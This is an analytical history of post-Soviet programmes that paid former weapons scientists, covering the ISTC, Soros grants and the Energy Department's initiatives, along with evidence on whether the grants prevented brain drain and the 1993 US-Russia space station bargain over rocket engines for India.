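Biological projects needed an active Western partner. Defensive and offensive research in biology look much alike in a proposal, and a colleague who visits the laboratory has a better chance of telling them apart. By 2001 every American-funded project had a Western collaborator, whatever its field. The National Research Council also valued these contacts because it believed scientists with Western colleagues would be less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. But the ISTC did not pay for the collaborators' travel, and many seem to have made about one short visit a year. Researchers at Arzamas-16 and elsewhere complained that Americans had supported their proposals enthusiastically and then taken little part.

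Once the board had approved a project, the scientists, the ISTC, the collaborators and the donors had to agree on a detailed work plan before anyone could sign the contract. The statute allowed 45 days for the expert reviews and at least another 45 for the board. The whole process took about six months in 1994 and 1995, but by the end of the decade it took some teams two to three years. One chemist complained to Smithson about the wait, since the project itself would last only two years. Smithson blamed ministries for holding up proposals, donors for keeping some of them for nine to twelve months, and some scientists for taking months to make simple corrections.

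Team members filled in time sheets, and the institute sent in quarterly financial and technical reports. The ISTC paid only after checking the financial report. At least once in each project, ISTC specialists spent a day at the institute, where they interviewed scientists in confidence, compared time sheets with the accounts and looked at the results. Pentagon auditors visited a sample of American-funded projects to count the equipment and confirm that the people doing the work were those named in the plan. These checks made it harder to invent hours, sell computers or put a director's friends on the payroll.

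Each contract specified the rooms, records and people that concerned the project, and the institute could keep inspectors away from the rest. Even so, some researchers and officials at Arzamas-16 feared that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets. Inspectors also had to give 20 to 35 days' notice. American officials told GAO that this gave scientists time to cover up problems.

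The contracts covered only the time that the ISTC paid for. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. For the rest of the year they were free to work on Russia's own nuclear weapons, and if they worked for someone else, the ISTC had no formal way of finding out. ISTC officials answered critics by saying that they wanted to offer other work so that fewer people would be tempted to sell what they knew, and that they had never aimed to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union.

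### What a grant was worth

By 1998 the average project had a budget of roughly $320,000 and lasted 30 months, according to Alessi and Lehman. Smithson says the recommended budget was 50 percent for salaries, 20 to 25 percent for equipment, and 10 percent each for travel and overheads. Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, according to GAO figures from around 2000, and the ISTC counted 220 days as a full working year.

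| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average budget | $320,000 |
| Half of it for salaries | $160,000 |
| Divided by $21 a day | about 7,600 days of work |
| Full-time posts over 30 months (550 days each) | about 14 |
| Half-time posts over the same period | about 28 |

Actual teams were probably somewhat larger, since junior staff cost less. The ISTC's first 593 projects involved 21,000 people, or about 35 each.

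On average, a grant covered half of a researcher's time and paid a senior scientist about $2,300 a year, or $190 a month. The average Russian wage was about $4 a day, or a little more than $70 a month over a full working year. A day on an ISTC project therefore paid as much as five days at the average wage. At the sister centre in Ukraine, where the average wage was about $2 a day, it paid as much as ten.

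Rubtsov had offered the engineers in Miass $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. That is roughly eight to twenty times the half-time grant, and even a full-time grant of $385 a month would have been only about a quarter of his lowest offer. The comparison is approximate because the offer dates from 1992 and the pay rates from around 2000, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The ISTC could not have outbid North Korea, so it depended on most specialists preferring to stay at home.

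Many recipients got much less than this. Nearly half of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked 50 days or fewer, so at $21 a day they received at most $1,050 for the year. In 2005 the ISTC paid $43.9 million directly to 24,984 scientists and team members, an average of about $1,750 each. Payments of that size would have mattered much more in 1995 than in 2005, after the Russian economy had recovered.

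### Other programmes, other recipients

Several other programmes tried to reach the same people or their colleagues. In the table, the figures for grants from the International Science Foundation, the charity of the American financier George Soros, come from the National Research Council. All other sums are from GAO.

| Programme | Recipient | Sum | Main conditions | Intended end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
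| ISTC, Moscow | Individual scientists on approved projects | $283 million for projects by March 2001 | Government clearance, weapons background, audits | Civilian work; American funding to stop by 2003 |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, Kyiv | As at the ISTC | $45 million for projects by March 2001 | As at the ISTC | Civilian work |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (US Energy Department) | Scientists and institutes, through American national laboratories | About $110 million by December 2000 | A weapons background for most of the team; later also an American company to share the cost | Private-sector jobs |
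| Nuclear Cities Initiative (US Energy Department) | Civilian ventures in the closed cities | About $16 million by December 2000 | An agreement between the two governments | Civilian jobs and a smaller weapons complex |
| Soros emergency grants | Scientists in basic research | $500 each to over 25,000 people | No weapons background needed | Survival through the immediate crisis |

Ukraine was reluctant to take part in a centre based in Moscow, so in 1993 it signed an agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden to set up its own. The new centre used nearly the same procedures but depended more on the United States, which provided 72 percent of its project funding, compared with 45 percent in Moscow, where the European Union provided 35 percent.

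The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention began in 1994. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) says the first projects paired American national laboratories directly with weapons institutes so work could start quickly. Later projects needed an American company to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind, such as equipment or staff time. Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) reports that about 75 companies had contributed $38 million. The idea was that a company with its own money at stake would choose research that could lead to a product, which would then pay for jobs after the subsidy ended.

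Much of the money stayed in the United States. Smithson's 1999 comparison of the programmes lists the ISTC's foreign collaborators as unpaid and those in the Energy Department's programme as receiving over 60 percent of a grant's value. After a critical GAO review that year, the department limited its own laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding. Congress also barred the programme from paying people who were still developing chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them, people who had never worked on weapons, and any institute that had been in contact about such weapons with a country of concern. It did not bar payments to people still working on nuclear warheads, perhaps because almost every institute the programme most wanted to reach was still doing that work.

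The Nuclear Cities Initiative of 1998 looked for civilian work for residents of the closed cities, beginning with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk, but did not pay scientists directly. It ended in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia had expired.

Defence conversion under the Nunn–Lugar programs had a similar aim, but it dealt with whole enterprises. American money helped companies start civilian production with Russian weapons plants, which were meant to end up supporting themselves through civilian sales. The National Research Council doubted that whole institutes could be converted, and quoted two American authors who thought defence and civilian work had different cultures and needed different skills. It had more hope for individual scientists, although their usual attitude was "We have a product, so you should buy it". One researcher in Russia had set up a company inside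 his institute to make laser measuring instruments, and had more orders than he could accept. A team at Arzamas-16 had orders for about 150 miniature devices and saw a market for tens of thousands, but had no factory to make them.

### Whom to pay, and for how long

The ISTC paid individuals because institutes were short of everything and would have spent the money on other things. Directors could still shift a grant-holder's state salary or research funds to colleagues who had no grant, and the National Research Council notes that some may have done this to keep pay fair. In those cases the institute in effect received part of the grant, and the scientist gained less than the daily rate suggests. This may not have been a bad result, since it spread the money to people whom the ISTC's projects did not reach. At Arzamas-16 the grants supported about 1,200 of the 20,000 staff for half their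 time. Technicians and guards who had no place on a project team got nothing directly.

Paying institutes openly would have reached more of them, but it would also have helped to keep the weapons complex going. Some members of Congress were already arguing that the aid was strengthening Russia's future military.

Soros's foundation could pay scientists faster than the ISTC because it did not have to check whether they had worked on weapons. It sent out its 25,000 grants shortly after it was set up in 1992. Each $500 grant was worth five months' pay to a mid-level researcher earning the mid-1990s wage of $100 a month. But the money went to basic research, and most recipients probably had little to sell to a foreign weapons programme. The ISTC's vetting made its grants better targeted but much slower. A quick, unconditional payment in 1992, followed by vetted projects once the centre was ready,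 might have combined the advantages of both. Some scientists in effect got this, but by accident, since nobody had planned the two programmes together.

Checking that scientists had a weapons background did not determine which kinds of weapons expertise to prioritize. In 1995, 63 percent of the experts on ISTC projects came from nuclear weapons work, 16 percent from missiles, 4 percent from biological weapons and 3 percent from chemical weapons. The National Research Council considered the share for biological and chemical weapons too small given the threat. By 2005, biotechnology and life sciences had become the largest field in the ISTC's research.

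The founders had expected Russia's move to a market economy to solve the problem within a few years, and American funding was due to end by 2003. In 1996 the National Research Council advised the government to keep paying until then and probably for longer, because one or two years of support would not turn a weapons scientist into a civilian one for good. The ISTC responded with a scheme, begun in 1997, in which companies such as 3M and Dow paid for research through the centre and shared its tax exemption. In 2005 partners in the scheme provided $21.5 million of the $51.3 million committed to new projects. Some of that money was still public because the partners also included American government departments, so the centre was less independent of aid than the partners' share suggests.

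The Energy Department aimed to create lasting jobs from the beginning, but GAO found that by 2007 it had no criteria for deciding when a scientist, an institute or a country no longer needed help. By then the State Department had assessed the institutes it supported through the two science centres and had a strategy for ending support to some of them, which considered factors such as whether an institute could pay salaries regularly. The Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department believed no longer needed American help. By 2009 the ISTC had spent about $815 million on more than 2,650 projects with over 75,000 scientists. *Nonproliferation Through Science Cooperation* (Owsiacki 2009), a presentation by one of the ISTC's deputy directors, describes its original mission as a "stop-gap".

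## Testing whether the grants kept scientists at home

The ISTC had paid 75,000 scientists by 2009. Some might otherwise have worked for Iran or North Korea, and many would have stayed in Russia without a grant. Evaluators can't directly tell the two groups apart, because they can't observe what a missile engineer who still lives in Miass would have done without the money.

### Why counting recipients is not enough

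A count of recipients includes everyone who was paid, even those who would have acted the same way without a grant. To estimate what difference the grants made, an evaluator has to compare recipients with similar people who received nothing. As late as 2004, Deborah Yarsike Ball knew of no systematic study before her own that had made this comparison for the American programmes.

The comparison is harder because few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, according to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). Suppose that one in a thousand of the 12,500 people in ISTC projects in March 1996 would have sold secrets without a grant. That is 12 or 13 people. Stopping them all would have been a success, but the others would have behaved the same way with or without the programme, and a dozen secret sales might have gone unnoticed anyway.

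Counting who stayed also misses leakage through the training of foreigners, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) considered a growing part of the problem. For example, anyone who taught on a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg would have counted as having stayed, but the Russian government closed the course in July 1998 on national security grounds.

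The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the ISTC had met its primary objective. But it defined that objective as giving weapons scientists opportunities for other work, so the centre could meet it by funding suitable projects, whether or not anyone had been about to leave. The council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It thought they were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States, because they now earned enough to survive at home. It also thought that international recognition countered the demoralisation that might make a foreign offer attractive. Both arguments are plausible, but all 13 institutes had ISTC projects, so the committee had no unfunded institutes for comparison.

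In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective. They tried to measure the programmes' effect with a survey.

### Asking scientists whether they would go

Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. In a lecture summarised by the Kennan Institute, Ball reported that 12 percent of the grant recipients were willing to move to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of the others.

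She also gave an overall figure of 21 percent, which does not match the 12 percent with grants and 25 percent without that she gave in the lecture. If half the sample had grants, those two figures would average 18.5 percent. For the average to be 21 percent, the share among those without grants would have to be 30 percent, not 25. The figures may come from different questions or from a statistical adjustment. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005), the published article, gives the overall share in its abstract as one-fifth, which is close to both 18.5 and 21 percent.

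The 13-point gap between recipients and others is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, it is roughly four times the standard error. Colleagues at the same institute probably think alike, so 600 answers from twenty institutes carry less information than 600 independent ones, but probably not so much less that chance could explain the gap.

The two groups may also have differed from the start, which is harder to rule out. Scientists who seek Western grants are more likely to speak English, have colleagues in the West and hope for a career there, so they might have little interest in moving to Tehran even if they don't win a grant. The 12 percent who had applied and failed would have made a better comparison group, since they had also wanted Western grants. But there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with the people who never applied.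 Ball found that recipients of Western grants were less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. This suggests that the gap does not simply reflect the difference between successful and unsuccessful scientists, although those with Western grants may already have been more attached to the West.

The survey also measured intentions, and scientists who would consider a job might not take it. The question was about work in their own field, which did not necessarily involve weapons. Some respondents may have hidden their willingness, and grant recipients had more reason to do so if they knew a Western donor was paying for the study.

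The State Department's ISTC programme commissioned the survey to evaluate its own support for Russian science. Ball worked at Livermore, a laboratory that took part in the Energy Department's grant programme, and ended the lecture by calling for adequate funding. Both therefore had an interest in the findings, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two places where a foreign buyer would have looked for a bomb designer. Ball found that scientists with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than their colleagues. This gives some reason to apply the result to these two institutes, but their staff lived behind fences, under closer watch and with fewer other jobs nearby.

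Even if the grants caused the whole gap, the number of departures they prevented depends on how often a willing scientist gets an offer and accepts it. Suppose one in fifty does. For every 100 scientists paid, 13 fewer are willing to go, so it takes about 385 grants to prevent one departure. At $2,300 a year for half of a senior scientist's time, 385 salaries over a 30-month project cost about $2.2 million. If only one willing scientist in a thousand goes, the cost is $44 million. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The lower figure would be good value if the person who stayed was a weapons designer, but not if it was a chemist with nothing dangerous to sell.

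### A cutoff at three publications

The emergency grants from George Soros's International Science Foundation allow a stronger test because the foundation awarded them by a simple rule. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three articles between 1988 and 1993 in international journals or leading Soviet ones. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Everyone who met these conditions and applied received $500, and nobody checked how they spent it.

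The $500 grant was worth more relative to wages in 1993 than it would have been in the mid-1990s. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, calculates that the average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month and that $500 was roughly a year's salary for a scientist. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant would make it possible to "survive at least during a year in science".

Simply comparing grant-holders with other scientists would have the same flaw as the survey, since people who publish more also differ in other ways. Ganguli compared scientists who had just met the rule with scientists who had just missed it. Even the difference between two publications and three is a large gap in output, so she used the date of the earliest paper to identify these near misses. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two articles in 1992 and one earlier article. The physicist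 whose earlier article appeared in 1988 would have qualified, while the one whose article appeared in 1987 would have missed out by a year. Apart from that date, there is little reason to expect their careers to differ.

Many scientists who qualified never applied. Among those just above the cutoff, 26 percent received the grant. So did 11 percent of those just below it, or so it appears, since the original applications no longer exist and Ganguli had to work out who was eligible from a database of publications. Crossing the cutoff thus raised the chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To find the effect of the grant itself, she divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in grant receipt:

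effect of the grant = (outcome just above the cutoff − outcome just below) ÷ (share with grants just above − share with grants just below)

Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 percent of the scientists just above the cutoff were still publishing, compared with 49.5 percent of those just below. Dividing this 5.9-point gap by 14.8 gives an effect of about 40 percentage points. This assumes the cutoff affected careers only through the grant. Ganguli's main estimates also use scientists further from the cutoff, 2,602 in all, to allow for trends over time.

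| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Effect of the grant, all | Outside Moscow | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7* |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9* | +3.6* | +1.4* |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points* | +38 points | −54 points* |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points* | −5 points* |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points* | +4 points* | −32 points |

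*Not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

For scientists near the cutoff, the grant more than doubled the number of papers they published between 1994 and 2002. To check that the method itself had not created the increase, Ganguli repeated the analysis with a cutoff of four publications, where everyone on both sides qualified. Neither grant receipt nor later publications jumped at that cutoff.

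The headline figure for the effect on staying in science is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of about 7 to 74 percentage points, which may be too narrow because the calculation groups scientists by only nine publication years. Ganguli also counts people as having stayed in science if they published at least one paper in the period, so someone who moved to a firm's laboratory and stopped publishing would count as having left.

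The $500 grants made in 1993 had their clearest effect on careers five or more years later. Ganguli suggests that the money helped people get through the worst of the crisis, kept them in touch with other researchers, or persuaded them that more funding would follow. The differences by location fit this explanation. Ganguli found no clear effect on staying in science in Moscow, which had better-paid jobs outside science and other sources of research money, but a large effect elsewhere.

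### Grants that may have helped people leave

A cash grant could discourage emigration by removing the need to go abroad to make a living, or encourage it by paying for the visa and the plane ticket. Ganguli found no significant effect on emigration overall, but in Moscow the grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who continued to publish. She concluded that it had prevented brain drain there.

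That figure is too large to take literally. Among the scientists just below the cutoff who continued to publish, only about 10 percent emigrated. Around two-fifths of this group worked in Moscow, so even if every emigrant had come from there, the Moscow rate would have been roughly 25 percent, and a grant can't reduce a rate of 25 percent by 32 points. The scientists whose grants depended on the cutoff may have been unusually mobile, which would help to explain the number. Even so, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

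The foundation's second grant had the opposite result. It gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams whose leaders had the best publication records, judged by the journals they had published in. Each leader divided the money among team members and received none of it directly. Ganguli matched each leader with a scientist in the same field and republic who had a similar record but no team grant. The leaders with team grants published about 8 percent more than the scientists they were matched with, and their emigration rate was 5.7 percentage points higher.

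Her explanation is that the money kept junior colleagues at work for a few years, which kept the leader productive and so attractive to foreign employers. Probable team members were 12 percentage points more likely to remain in science between 1994 and 1997, but not afterwards. But matching is a weaker method than the cutoff, because the leaders who won had slightly better records than their matches, and better scientists were more likely to emigrate anyway. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli found that among more than 15,000 Russian scientists, those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

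These findings on emigration remain provisional. The abstract of the journal version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) again reports that the $500 grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science, with lasting effects. It does not mention the team grants or the effect on brain drain claimed in the 2011 abstract.

But support from abroad could plausibly also help scientists emigrate. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 particle and nuclear physicists left after the Soviet collapse. Many could move easily because their institutes already belonged to international collaborations, and Western laboratories offered fellowships and visiting posts. Soros wanted to preserve science in the region, so each departure was a loss for him. A physicist's move to Geneva did not defeat the purpose of a programme meant to keep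 weapons knowledge from Iran, even if Moscow regretted the move.

All of the Soros recipients were basic scientists who published in open journals, so Ganguli's results do not directly apply to weapons designers, whose most important work was secret. Her method could not have identified the designers or followed their careers. It counts scientists as having emigrated when they list a foreign address on a published paper, so it would miss someone who had gone to work on missiles in North Korea. Her finding that a small sum changed careers where people had few alternatives may still carry over, because the closed cities were more like the provinces than like Moscow in this respect.

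More recent evidence from a richer setting is consistent with that. *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026) summarises a study by Marco Seeber and colleagues of a European Union grant for experienced researchers. Winners had an 8.2 percent higher chance of settling in the host country than rejected applicants. The effect was concentrated among people with fewer options, such as those without a permanent post. A committee chose the winners for the strength of their proposals, so some of the difference probably reflects the researchers themselves rather than the grant. But the comparison is still fairer than the one Ball and Gerber could make with only 70 rejected applicants.

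### The audit of the Energy Department's programme

The Energy Department reported that its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians by April 2007 and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. In its audit that year, GAO examined whether these people had any weapons knowledge to sell, but did not estimate how many would have sold it without the program.

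The auditors examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and obtained full payment records for 97 of them. Of the 6,453 people paid on those 97 projects, 3,472, or 54 percent, had not claimed any weapons experience. This group received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. On a $1 million project to develop a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 participants claimed no such experience. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of each team to have worked on weapons in Soviet times, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Officials at five of the laboratories running the programme thought the target was 50 percent, and one official did not know there was a minimum.

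GAO did not choose its projects at random, so the 54 percent may not hold for the whole programme. If it does, about 7,700 of the 16,770 people claimed weapons experience. Those claims are also uncertain. The institutes had an incentive to exaggerate, and the Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly resisted making scientists declare their weapons work. Three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law prohibited them from asking, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdotes. The department described as many as ten stages of review, but representatives of five laboratories told GAO that they did not have the time or means to check anyone's credentials. In 1999, GAO had asked for better data on participants' backgrounds.

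The job figures were no more reliable, because the department depended on companies and institutes to report them in good faith. GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects that the department considered commercial successes and could not confirm many of the jobs. The department claimed 350 jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there said that only 160 people had worked on the projects, most of them part time. The officials could not account for any jobs at other participating institutes.

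Of the people paid on the 97 projects, 972 were born in 1970 or later and were therefore unlikely to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or another Western country. In those cases the grants did affect where scientists worked, but the programme had no reason to pay for keeping a young scientist at a former weapons institute instead of at a Western university or company.

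Officials at Livermore defended paying younger scientists by arguing that one generation can pass its weapons expertise to the next. This concern is reasonable because much of the skill is tacit. But if expertise spreads this way, helping a weapons institute recruit may increase the number of people who have it. The effect depends on what the recruits work on for the rest of their time, which the programme did not monitor closely enough to establish.

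Slow payment made the grants less useful as protection against foreign offers. Russian and Ukrainian scientists told the auditors that they regularly waited between three months and a year for money they had already earned. By September 2007 the programme had about $30 million unspent, more than Congress had given it for that year.

The department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations, rejected two and took no position on one. It rejected the most important one, to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO replied that the department's 2004 and 2006 internal reviews had covered all its work with weapons scientists, not this programme in particular, and that circumstances had changed since the Nuclear Cities Initiative ended.

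### A checklist for judging a programme

The following checks would have answered many of the questions the Russian programmes left open. Most need to be in place before the first payment.

1. Follow the people who narrowly missed a grant as well as those who received one. If there isn't enough money for every qualified applicant, a fixed cutoff or a lottery will create a fair comparison group.
2. Keep the applications, including the unsuccessful ones.
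3. Have someone with no stake in the answer check whether recipients have the knowledge that the programme is worried about.
4. Ask recipients and non-recipients about actual foreign offers, including who made them, what the work was and what happened next. A figure for willingness is hard to interpret without knowing how often offers arrive.
5. Record where people go when they leave. A job in Boston, a shop in Moscow and a missile institute in Pyongyang should not all count as brain drain.
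6. Look for leakage through people who stay, such as courses for foreign students, remote contracts and sales of documents.
7. Find out what recipients do with the rest of their time, and whether the money is helping weapons institutes to hire.
8. Measure how long payments take to reach a scientist's bank account.
9. Update the estimate of the danger. In 2007 the Energy Department was still setting its targets from a 1991 assessment of the number of Soviet weapons scientists.
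10. Pay for the evaluation from a separate budget, and decide beforehand what result would justify ending the grants.

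## Admitting Russia to the space station in return for missile restraint

The 1991 contract to supply India with rocket engines and the know-how to make them was an official deal, so the United States could end it only by negotiating with the Russian government. In 1993 the United States offered Russia a place in its planned space station and access to the commercial satellite launch market. Russia agreed not to export the remaining engine technology and to follow the export rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

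### The engines for India

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed the contract in January 1991 with Glavkosmos, which sold the Soviet space industry's products abroad. Glavkosmos was to supply two upper stages for a satellite launcher, with an option on three more, and the technology to make such stages in India. The stages' engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both extremely cold. These propellants let a rocket of a given weight carry a much heavier satellite. An opinion article in The Week puts the contract's value at about $120 million, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* gives an estimate of $350 million.

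The MTCR's most tightly controlled category includes rocket engines with a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. Total impulse is the mass of the propellant multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Each Indian stage would hold 12.5 tonnes of propellant, and hydrogen engines expel their exhaust at roughly 4,500 metres per second:

12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds

The stage was therefore about fifty times the threshold. It would still have made a poor weapon, because liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that uses it can't be kept fuelled and ready to fire. Russian and Indian officials said the technology had only peaceful uses, and no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. But President Clinton told Yeltsin that American experts thought the sale could help India develop a way to deliver nuclear weapons.

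Russia had not joined the MTCR, but the United States believed that Russia had promised to respect the regime's spirit. American law had also required sanctions for such sales since 1990. In May 1992 the United States banned trade with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, later said he had warned colleagues that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure, but that nobody would listen.

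### How the bargain came together

Russian space officials proposed a joint station to save their own programme. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes both countries' programmes as being in difficulty at the start of 1993. Clinton's budget director had suggested cancelling Space Station Freedom, the American project, and in March Clinton ordered a cheaper design. Russia wanted to replace Mir, its ageing station, but had little money. On 16 March Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, and Yuri Semenov, head of the spacecraft builder Energia, wrote to NASA that a joint station could save "billions of dollars".

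Clinton and Yeltsin met in Vancouver in early April. At dinner on the first evening, Clinton proposed a joint council on energy and space to help Russia earn hard currency, according to the White House's declassified *Working Dinner with President Boris Yeltsin* (1993). The next morning, Yeltsin raised the Indian contract himself. The White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993) records him saying that Russia could not go back on the contract completely, but might deliver the engines without the technology if the United States agreed to let Russia launch satellites commercially.

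The two governments settled on almost exactly these terms, but it took them more than three months. Yeltsin reportedly also wanted money to replace the income from India. The Americans replied that the station and the launch market were incentive enough. When talks failed in June, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin postponed a visit to Washington for the first meeting of the council. It had by then become a commission, which he and Vice President Al Gore would lead. The United States threatened to impose sanctions on more Russian organisations from 15 July, which would have kept Russia out of the launch market.

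Clinton telephoned Yeltsin on 28 June and said that the law gave him little discretion. Yeltsin replied that the dispute was a matter for experts and said that Russia was "prepared to join the Freedom project", according to the White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Federation* (1993). When they met in Tokyo on 10 July, Clinton said he had thought they had already agreed to end the Indian deal, and added that Russia had much to gain from launches and joint space projects. Yeltsin again mentioned Freedom, and said that he had dismissed his negotiators and was putting Koptev in charge, according to the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993). Koptev, now Russia's chief negotiator on missile exports, also ran the agency that would gain most from the station.

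Koptev's delegation agreed in Washington on 15 July that Russia would follow MTCR standards and deliver finished engines to India, but transfer no more technology or production equipment. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station. Also on 16 July, a Russian official told India's ambassador in Moscow that "unforeseen circumstances" prevented Glavkosmos from completing the transfer.

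Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the main agreements in Washington on 2 September and announced plans for a joint station. The United States had negotiated directly with Russia, although Japan, Canada and nine European countries were already partners in Freedom. Those partners formally invited Russia on 6 December, and Chernomyrdin accepted in Moscow on 16 December. Russia became a full member of the MTCR in 1995.

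### Terms on paper and terms understood

| Term | Given by | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Missile exports to follow MTCR standards | Russia | Memorandum of 2 September 1993 |
| No further engine technology for India | Russia | Agreement of July 1993; new terms with India in 1994 |
| Modules, launches and experience of long flights | Russia | Joint plan of 1 November 1993 |
| Access to the commercial launch market | United States | Agreement of 2 September 1993 |
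| $400 million for space services | United States | Promised in September 1993; contract of June 1994 |
| Partnership in the station | United States and its partners | Invitation of 6 December 1993 |
| Civilian work for missile engineers | Both | Understood |
| Support for Yeltsin's government | United States | Understood |

American officials openly connected the missile and space terms. According to the White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993), the July agreement "cleared the way" for more cooperation in space. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), the official describing the agreements put the missile memorandum "at the head of the list". The Independent likewise reported that Russia had promised to control missile exports and cancel the Indian order in return for the station deal.

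The connection was much weaker in the space agreements themselves. In the passage that Logsdon and Millar quote from the invitation, the partners spoke of "building broad cooperative relationships with Russia" and did not mention missiles. The $400 million contract paid for specific work. About $335 million was for extending Mir's life and using it for research and tests, including up to ten visits by the American space shuttle and two years of astronaut time. The other $65 million was for design and planning for the new station. Existing US law allowed sanctions if Russia broke its promise on missiles, but these documents did not specify when Russia would lose its contract or its place in the station. Congress did not write such a condition into law until 2000.

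The $400 million was also less than Russia wanted. Ten days after the signing in June 1994, Koptev said he would have liked four times as much, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia* reported. With further purchases, NASA paid Russia about $800 million in all between 1994 and 1998. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, puts NASA's planned purchases for fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million. It describes them as by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian government and private organisations.

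### Why Washington wanted Russia in

The station badly needed political support. In June 1993 the House of Representatives defeated an attempt to cancel it by a single vote, 216 to 215. By then NASA had spent $11.2 billion without launching any hardware, according to SpaceRef. A second attempt failed a week later by 24 votes, so the one-vote margin exaggerates how close the project was to cancellation. But in 1994, with Russia now a partner, the station survived a similar vote by more than a hundred votes. Logsdon and Millar credit the Russian partnership with winning this support, though the redesign may also have helped.

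Clinton's advisers also wanted to help Yeltsin in his struggle with parliament. They were looking for a dramatic proposal to take to Vancouver, and a joint station would bring Russia money and prestige. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who had run Soviet space science before emigrating to the United States, argued with a colleague that Russia could preserve its technological standing by staying in space while it cut its nuclear arsenal. Hardliners could then less easily accuse Yeltsin of letting the country decline.

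Finding work for engineers was an older aim. The Bush administration had used it to justify buying Russian space technology in 1992. The station suited this purpose better than many ISTC projects because it employed organisations that built rockets. Energia and Khrunichev, the two companies with the most to gain, also made military spacecraft and missile parts. Some American critics therefore asked why the United States should support an industry that had produced much of the Soviet threat.

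The White House had other reasons to want Russia in the station, and Koptev had proposed the merger anyway, so the aim of curbing missile exports probably did not prompt the offer. But missile restraint was the condition that held up the agreement. Chernomyrdin postponed his June visit because the Indian dispute remained open, and the space talks moved ahead within a day of the July compromise. The United States therefore obtained a concession on missiles by offering something it already had reasons to give.

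This meant Washington gave up little in the bargain, but it also weakened the threat to expel Russia. Once Congress had accepted the station partly because Russia was in it, carrying out that threat would have endangered the station.

### Objections in Moscow, India and Washington

The July agreement caused an outcry in Moscow. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the parliament's chairman and a rival of Yeltsin, said scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace". Civic Union, an opposition bloc, accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support. Glavkosmos argued that Koptev had no authority to change the contract, and promised to keep fulfilling it until the government ordered otherwise. A Russian Space Agency spokesman agreed that the delegation had only initialled the agreement and that Chernomyrdin still had to sign it, but a senior American diplomat insisted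 that the delegation had been authorised to sign.

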